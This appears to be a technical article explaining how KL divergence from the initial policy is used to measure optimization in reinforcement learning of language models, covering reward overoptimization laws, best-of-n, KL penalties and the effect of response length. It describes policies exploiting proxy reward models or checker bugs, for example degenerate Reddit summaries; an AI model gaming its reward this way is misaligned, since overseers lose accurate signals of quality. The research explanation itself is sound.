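# KL divergence as a measure of optimization in long reinforcement learning runs

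## KL divergence, the initial policy and reward overoptimization

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning use it to track how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Many also use it as a proxy for the amount of optimization a model has undergone, which is harder to define. The best-known studies of reward overoptimization, in which training pushes a model too hard toward its reward, have KL on the horizontal axis of their plots.

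### Training against a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each token in the response. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

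In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. A round is roughly one training step, though laboratories count steps differently. The initial policy is the model before the first step.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in three stages. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them by supervised learning. Contractors then ranked model outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trained the supervised model to produce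 outputs that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model only approximates human preferences. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. The score that training maximizes is therefore called a proxy reward, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge model or a rule. Studying what the proxy misses requires a second score, the gold reward, which represents true quality and is not used in training.

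Human ratings can serve as the gold score, but they are expensive, and tracing a smooth curve takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem with a synthetic setup. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point. The limitation is that "true quality" in their curves means the score from another neural network.

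### When the proxy and the truth part ways

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. OpenAI researchers had already seen it with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing each to a different degree against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries in their judgment. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

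The summaries from the far end of that range are strange. A 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by more in the same style and a misspelled plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of rent had nearly the same template. The rough gist of each post survived, so the policy had not simply broken down but had learned a style that one particular reward model scored highly.

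Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes reward overoptimization from overfitting, since the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite measure what training was meant to improve.

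Reward overoptimization sets in only after a while, partly because the reward model was trained largely on text from the initial policy or closely related policies, and its scores are most reliable on that kind of text. As the policy moves away, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Distance from the initial policy is therefore a natural quantity to track, and the field settled on KL divergence to measure it.

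### Computing KL

Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference policy, the model against which one measures. In the overoptimization studies the reference is the initial policy, but it need not be. The KL divergence for a prompt is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: take the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's probability, and average it over the policy's own responses.

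Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The second term is negative because B has become less probable. The total is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms (with base-2 logarithms, the same KL would be 0.531 bits). A log ratio of one nat means that a response is e, or about 2.7, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Each additional nat multiplies this ratio by e, so at a KL of 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

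The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the reference first, the same pair of distributions gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. This literature conventionally puts the policy first, a direction practitioners call the reverse KL. As Lambert explains in *Regularization*, this direction gives a large value when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. It penalizes the policy much less for abandoning responses. If training eliminated B altogether, the KL in the two-response example would rise only to 0.693, whereas with the reference first it would be infinite. Putting the policy first is also practical because the average is taken over text that the policy already generates during training.

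KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though people, including Lambert, often call it "KL distance". It fails for two reasons: it generally changes when the two policies are swapped, and the KLs of two steps through an intermediate policy can sum to less than the direct KL. In the example, an intermediate policy of (0.7, 0.3) would have a KL of 0.082 from the reference, and the final policy would have a KL of 0.116 from the intermediate one. These sum to about 0.2 nats, while the KL of the final policy from the reference is 0.368. So the KLs between successive checkpoints of a run do not generally add up to the KL from the start.

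### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a proxy without any training. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure defines a new policy. If ties between draws are negligible, its KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Drawing 1,000 responses gives about 5.9 nats. Drawing 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives only about 10.

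Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which also had a good gold score. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score below zero. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Gold scores are this erratic on single prompts, and their smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues plotted those averages against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one simple law for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning.

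In reinforcement learning, the KL depends on how long the run lasts and on whether the objective includes a KL penalty, so no single parameter like n fixes it. The penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) from the reward r(y) of each response, where β is a weight chosen by the experimenter. With β = 0.1 in the two-response example, A loses 0.059 points of reward and B gains 0.161. The deduction averages 0.037 over the policy's responses, which is β times the KL.

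With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). For this policy to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) at β = 0.1, response A has to score 0.22 points higher than B. If the gap is smaller, the optimal policy stays closer to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep the text within the range where the reward model is valid. Their tasks asked for continuations of a passage in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and because the raters judged only style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent.

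Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" therefore set a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each update, the controller computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text, in continuations of just 24 tokens.

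With this adaptive controller, a team chose a target KL in advance and monitored KL throughout the run. By the time of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most recent implementations had gone back to a fixed β. According to Lambert, researchers still monitor KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Researchers can also measure KL without penalizing it. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and still reported their results as a function of KL.

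### What a long run looks like now

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses no reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program or an answer key checks the output, for example by matching the final answer to a math problem or running tests on code. Tulu 3 otherwise kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. A checker is harder to fool than a learned model of human preferences, but the reward it gives is still a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

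According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks partly because of overoptimization, having seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. For the same reason, a later stage used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. The purely rule-based run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps, with responses limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards.

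Length limits have kept rising. NVIDIA trained with a maximum of 48,000 and then 64,000 tokens in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and with 80,000 and then 128,000 a few months later in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Many runs also omit the KL penalty, including all five in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). But the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which took only about 30 steps with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, kept a penalty.

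InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, whose setting Gao and colleagues adopted for their laws, used 256,000 responses of at most about 1,000 tokens each, in some 500 batches. The initial policy was the reference throughout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used about 5.3 million responses, and its limit on response length was more than thirty times as high, later more than sixty. Its reference policy changed every 400 steps.

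In the training curves of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open reasoning model, KL from the reference rises gradually while responses get longer and rewards increase. How much of this rise is optimization, and how much comes from longer responses or from the way the team computed KL? And if two long runs reach the same KL by different routes, with different numbers of steps and amounts of compute, has training optimized equally hard against the reward in both?

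## Why the overoptimization laws use the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and later studies kept using d. Two arguments support this choice. The first applies to almost any reward, but only when the policy changes slightly. The second applies to changes of any size, but only if the rewards of the initial policy's responses roughly follow a bell curve. A run of thousands of steps may not meet either condition.

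### The two laws

In the synthetic setup, a GPT-3 policy answered InstructGPT prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair was labeled as preferred, without noise. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on up to 90,000 labeled pairs and kept another 10,000 for validation. In the main experiments, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO. They then shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

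For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d).

α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Since d² is the KL, the best-of-n law is equivalent to α·√KL − β·KL. Using d instead of KL makes the early part of the curve nearly straight.

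The best-of-n law is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL at the peak. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score.) The reinforcement learning law peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Relative to where it peaks, the reinforcement learning curve therefore falls more slowly.

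Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the data to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the smaller range predicted the new gold scores well. The prediction came before the new data, but the extrapolation was not very long, since sixty times as many samples raised d, the square root of KL, only from 2.4 to 3.2.

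The reinforcement learning law is less well supported. Gao and colleagues checked that a fit to the low-KL part of the curves extended to the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing all the curves. The law also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d required a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

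The proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward, even though optimization directly increases the proxy. The proxy reward eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well, and fits to the data at low KL underestimated the proxy scores at higher KL.

KL was a convenient measure of how far optimization had gone within one method. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and for reinforcement learning the same α worked for all sizes while β fell as the proxy grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. KL was less useful for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same gold reward.

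### Small changes to the policy

Gao and colleagues justified the square root by citing Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When they plotted the reward model's score against √KL over the course of training, the lines for the different sizes were roughly straight and parallel. They explained this with a series expansion.

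Suppose training multiplies the reference's probability ρ(y) of each response by 1 + ε·h(y), where ε is a small number and h gives the direction of the change. The probabilities still have to sum to one, so h must average to zero under the reference. For small ε, ln(1 + εh) is approximately εh − ε²h²/2, and therefore

KL = Σ ρ · (1 + εh) · ln(1 + εh) ≈ ε · Σ ρh + (ε²/2) · Σ ρh².

The first sum is zero, which leaves only the ε² term, so the KL is proportional to ε². The average reward changes by ε · Σ ρhr, which is proportional to ε. The reward gain is therefore proportional to √KL.

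The argument holds only if Σ ρhr is nonzero. The sum would be zero if the initial policy were already at a maximum of the reward, because small changes to the policy would then have no first-order effect on the reward. As Bai and colleagues note, nobody has optimized the initial policy for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum.

The earlier example with two equally likely responses shows how accurate the quadratic approximation is. Raising the probability of one response from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 0.7, twice the change, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. At 0.9, the approximation gives 0.32 nats and the true value is 0.368, so the estimate is still only about 13% too low.

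In this regime d behaves like a length. The KLs of the steps from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9 add up to much less than the KL of the direct step from 0.5 to 0.9, but their square roots add up to 0.63, close to the direct step's 0.61. The square roots nearly add because both steps go in the same direction. Two small steps in unrelated directions behave like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, so their KLs add instead.

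Gao and colleagues relied on the first case when they considered training in k stages, with fresh human feedback and a new reward model at each stage. If every stage covers a distance d/k, the distances add up and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β·ln(d/k)) = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

Splitting the run into k stages would then gain β·d·ln k over a single stage. They did not test this and expected the law to break down for very short stages.

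Bai and colleagues inferred from their straight lines that most of their training stayed in the small-change regime. This seems optimistic, because they mention KLs of typically less than 100 nats, and even 10 nats is a very large change in the probability of a whole response. The expansion could still hold token by token, because the KL of a response is a sum over its tokens and each of them may have shifted only slightly. But the reward would also have to keep responding linearly to all those shifts together, and the expansion doesn't guarantee this. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL, which can be proved under a condition on the rewards.

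### Normally distributed rewards

Take one prompt, and suppose that the rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Write t for 1/β. The density of the rewards then becomes proportional to

exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)) · exp(t·r).

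Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(r − μ − tσ²)²/(2σ²)). This is the same bell curve moved to the right by tσ², so the mean reward has risen by tσ².

The cost in KL follows from the log of the new density divided by the old one, which works out at t(r − μ) − t²σ²/2. Under the new curve r − μ averages tσ², so the log ratio averages t²σ² − t²σ²/2 = t²σ²/2. That is the KL between the two reward distributions. It is also the KL between the two policies, because the reweighting treats all responses with the same reward alike. Solving for t gives t = √(2·KL)/σ, and the gain in mean reward is

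tσ² = σ · √(2·KL).

With a budget of 2 nats, the mean reward can rise by two standard deviations. Four standard deviations take 8 nats.

No other policy does better at the same KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof, which starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ ρ) + ln E_ρ[exp(f)],

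where E_π and E_ρ are averages over responses from the policy and from the reference. To see why it holds, move the KL to the left. The left side is then the average, under the policy, of ln(ρ·exp(f)/π). An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the latter is at most ln E_ρ[exp(f)].

Now set f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. For normally distributed rewards the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

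gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2·KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ·√(KL/2), so their sum is σ·√(2·KL), which is exactly what the reweighted policy achieves.

The bound holds for any rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, as Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Under that condition, a better training algorithm cannot exceed the bound, because at a given KL it depends only on the rewards of the reference policy's own responses. Heavier tails allow larger gains at the same KL, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives separate bounds for them.

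The bound is another reason to distrust the reinforcement learning law near the origin. The law has infinite slope at d = 0, so for small d it would rise above any straight line through the origin, including the bound σ·√2·d.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact expression that holds for any reward distribution. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy raises the average reward over the reference's by β times the sum of the two KLs, one with the policy first and one with the reference first. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the gain is 0.1 × (0.368 + 0.511) = 0.088. This matches the direct calculation, in which the policy puts 0.4 more probability on a response worth 0.22 points more. The paper presents its result as disproving the square-root law. That seems too strong, since for normally distributed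 rewards the two KLs are equal and the expression reduces to σ·√(2·KL). The result does show that the square root is a special case and that other reward distributions can produce a differently shaped curve.

None of this explains why the gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimizing the proxy then raises the gold reward by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the gold variance divided by the total variance. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy, however far optimization goes. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall.

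Gao and colleagues therefore interpreted noise of this kind as lowering α, and attributed most of β to the proxy becoming less reliable on text unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better because that held for every answer it was trained on.

Mroueh derived an upper bound on the gold reward, σ·√(2·KL) minus a multiple of KL, that closely resembles the best-of-n law. But the derivation assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, which is roughly what needs explaining. The subtracted KL is also that of a different policy, the one that would be optimal for the gold reward. So theory explains the rise in gold reward well, but the exact form of the fall still comes from fitting curves to data.

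### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

Gao and colleagues computed the KL of their best-of-n policies from n, using ln n − (n − 1)/n, rather than measuring it. The derivation replaces each response's reward with its rank u, the fraction of the reference's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

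The highest of n independent ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹, and because the reference density is 1, the same expression is also the density ratio. The KL is therefore

∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The integral on the right equals −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. The reward itself has dropped out, and only the order of the responses mattered.

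The formula assumes there are no ties, but a language model has a finite number of possible responses of a given length and can produce the same one twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the good answer approaches 1 and the KL approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula already gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

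The formula is accurate when repeated draws are unlikely. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so n²·δ has to be far below one. Long free-form answers usually satisfy this for moderate n, because any exact wording is very unlikely. Short answers may not, since one like "A sponge" could easily come up more than once in 60,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference's probability of the selected response.

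Ties between different responses have the same effect, and they are very common when the reward is pass or fail. Suppose a tenth of the initial policy's answers pass, and best-of-n picks at random among those that do. After a few dozen draws, best-of-n nearly always returns a passing answer, so more draws change almost nothing. The KL levels off at 2.3 nats, while the value given by the formula keeps rising with n.

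### The cost of making a rare response certain

The 2.3 nats are an instance of a general rule. Suppose the reference policy has probability p of producing some kind of response, such as a correct proof or an answer that exploits a bug in the checker. A policy that always produces that kind of response has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy. This minimum is 2.3 nats when p is 1 in 10 and 6.9 nats when p is 1 in 1,000.

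The method with the smallest KL is to drop all other responses and scale up the remaining ones equally. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the log ratio ln(π/ρ) is ln(1/p) for all of them, and so is its average, the KL. Jensen's inequality proves that this is the minimum. The average of ln(ρ/π) over the policy's responses is at most the logarithm of their total probability under the reference, which is ln p. The KL is minus this average, so it is at least ln(1/p).

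Aouad and colleagues use the same fact in their proofs, where selecting one response out of s equally likely ones gives a KL divergence of ln s. The fact also explains why the KL divergence of best-of-n is slightly less than ln n. The best of 1,000 draws has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats instead of 6.9 because it is in the top thousandth of responses only about 63% of the time.

Raising a response's probability only partway to 1 requires less KL. A policy needs at least 2.8 nats to raise a one-in-a-thousand response to a probability of 50%. These figures are minimums, and a policy can add any amount of KL by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the reward. The minimum depends only on how often the initial policy produced the rare response, so it is the same for a brilliant solution and an exploit.

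For pass/fail rewards, this rule is more informative than the square-root bound. The bound still holds, and Mroueh notes that for bounded rewards it follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. For a reward of 0 or 1, it limits the gain in the pass rate to √(KL/2). If the initial policy passes one time in a thousand, the bound allows a near-perfect pass rate at about 2 nats, but the true minimum is close to 6.9 nats.

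The curve also has a different shape. On such a task, raising the pass rate from 25% to 50% increases the minimum KL from 1.2 to 2.8 nats, a factor of 2.4, whereas under a square-root law it would increase by a factor of about 4. Theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect a straight line against d on hard problems with verifiable rewards.

### Later tests of the axis

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the axis on methods that use neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Direct alignment algorithms are based on the formula for the optimal policy, which is ρ · exp(r/β) up to rescaling. Solving it for r shows that any policy π is optimal for the reward β · ln(π/ρ), up to a constant for each prompt. One can then train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected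 responses so that this implicit reward is higher for the preferred one.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of β, for one pass through about 92,000 comparisons. Instead of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the percentage of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

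As in earlier work, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose KL constraints, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model reached much higher KLs at the same settings, and its win rate started to fall almost at once. Gao and colleagues had seen little effect of policy size, but their proxy was a separate model of fixed size. In direct alignment, the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker proxy.

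The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with about half the error of a parabola in KL, but a parabola in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the law. The experiment therefore supports the square root but can't distinguish between the logarithmic and best-of-n forms. Win rate is also an awkward substitute for gold reward, because it must stay between 0 and 100%, while the gold reward in the laws can fall without limit.

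The most recent test concerns a question that Gao and colleagues left open. They had found that more comparisons make a better proxy, but the constants depended on the amount of data less neatly than on the size of the proxy. Aouad and colleagues propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gold reward grows like

√min(log M, K).

In their model there is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction q of the pool relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2qM are relevant to any given prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them yields only the average reward. A policy can do no better than pick the top response among the 2qM, and the highest of m normal draws lies at most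 about σ·√(2·ln m) above the mean. The policy's gain over the average reward is therefore limited by the lower of two ceilings, about σ·√(2·ln(2qM)) from the data and σ·√(2K) from a KL budget of K.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. Their construction applies the M comparisons to every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are free of noise. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

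Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they used the gold model's scores to label the preferred response in 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated the analysis with policy tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

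For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes. A line in √M explained 80.3%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

The slow growth of the gain with M seems well established, but the square root around the logarithm is less certain. In the first comparison, log M without the root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit the smallest proxy very slightly better than the square root did. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin. The assumption of normal rewards held only approximately. Aouad and colleagues examined the distribution of gold scores on four prompts, and all four distributions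 were skewed toward low values.

These experiments involved no policy training. All the responses came from the fixed reference policy and had at most 1,024 tokens. Best-of-n reached about 8 nats by the formula, and reweighting 8,192 samples cannot exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. The law also describes the best gold reward available within a KL budget, so it levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

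## How response length changes the KL reading

The arguments for d treat a response as a single item that the policy picks from a list. But every token can add to the KL, so two policies that differ slightly at each token are much further apart over 20,000 tokens than over 100.

### From tokens to whole responses

Write y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of a response y. Since the probability of y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its log ratio is a sum:

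ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) = Σ ln( π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over the positions t and the vertical bar means "given the text so far".

The KL is the average of this sum over the policy's own responses. Take one position and hold the text before it fixed. If the policy draws the next token, the average log ratio at that position is, by definition, the KL between the two next-token distributions. Call it KLₜ. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

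KL(π ‖ ρ) = E_π[ Σ KLₜ ].

The left side is the sequence KL. Responses vary in length, so *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has both models repeat the end marker forever after a response ends in its proof. Both models do this with probability 1, so the extra positions add nothing to the KL.

The average runs over text that the policy writes, so a disagreement between the two models adds little to the KL if it occurs only in contexts the policy rarely produces. Suppose a response has two tokens. The reference picks A or B as the first token with equal probability, and the policy picks A 90% of the time, which gives 0.368 nats as before. After A the models agree completely, and after B they again differ by 0.368 nats. The policy writes B only 10% of the time, so the sequence KL is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.405 nats.

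Dividing the sequence KL by the average number of tokens in a response gives the per-token KL. At 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token response has a sequence KL of 0.1 nats, and a 20,000-token response has 20 nats. The values of d, the square root of the sequence KL, are 0.32 and 4.5, although the two models differ by the same amount per token.

The KL in the bound σ·√(2·KL) is the sequence KL, because the reward in its derivation belongs to a whole response. The best-of-n formula also uses sequence KL, since best-of-n selects whole responses, and Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n in the same units. Using a per-token KL of 0.001 in the bound gives a maximum gain of 0.045 standard deviations. Over a 20,000-token response, that per-token value corresponds to a sequence KL of 20 nats, and the correct maximum is 6.3 standard deviations, which rules out very little.

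It is unclear how the overoptimization laws apply to long responses, because they contain no term for length and Gao and colleagues fitted them to short answers. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 25 nats when responses have 500 tokens, or 0.05 nats per token. With 20,000-token responses, the peak might stay at 25 nats, which is 0.00125 nats per token, or it might stay at 0.05 nats per token, which is 1,000 nats. The fits don't establish which of these is closer to the truth.

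Responses have become much longer since 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 6 nats for 24-token continuations. That target allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token, and the same rate over 20,000 tokens would total 5,000 nats.

### When responses get longer during training

In many reasoning runs, responses lengthen during training, so the sequence KL can rise even if the per-token KL stays flat. Suppose the sequence KL rises from 2 to 24 nats while the average response grows from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. Of that twelvefold rise, a factor of six comes from length and a factor of two from the per-token KL, which doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 nats. For a curve like the one in *Olmo 3*, where KL and length rise together, a reader needs to know whether the KL is summed or averaged over tokens, because longer responses at the same per-token KL would raise only the sum.

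Writing longer responses is itself a change in the policy, so it would be wrong to subtract the effect of length as if it were an artifact. For example, if a reference policy ends its response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every token, its responses average 1,000 tokens. If training lowers that probability to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the KL at each token is about 0.00067 nats, which adds up to 6.7 nats over an average response of 10,000 tokens.

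Training can also lengthen responses with a smaller increase in KL divergence. If a tenth of the reference's responses are already long and training makes every response long, the KL divergence is at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats, because making an outcome of probability p certain requires at least ln(1/p). Most of that divergence could come from a few early tokens that commit the policy to a long answer.

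A per-token average can make such concentrated changes look negligible. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a thousand to certainty takes at least 6.9 nats. That averages 0.069 nats per token over a 100-token response, but only 0.00035 over 20,000 tokens. A drift of 0.00035 nats at every token would produce the same average and sum, so neither number shows whether the change is concentrated. Some libraries therefore also log the largest per-token value. A sample log in the documentation for twinkle-kit, a training toolkit, lists an average KL of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.15.

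### Which tokens change

Meng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how the changes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are spread over a response. They mainly compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty and gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, and one using SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the researchers compared its next-token distribution with the base model's at each position of the same text.

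They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It averages the two next-token distributions, then averages the KL of each distribution from that midpoint. The result doesn't depend on the order of the distributions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the statistics. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability.

For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL. In the two-response example, where the probabilities go from 50–50 to 90–10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.102 and the KL is 0.368. Meng and colleagues counted a position as highly divergent if its Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1, so this shift would only just qualify.

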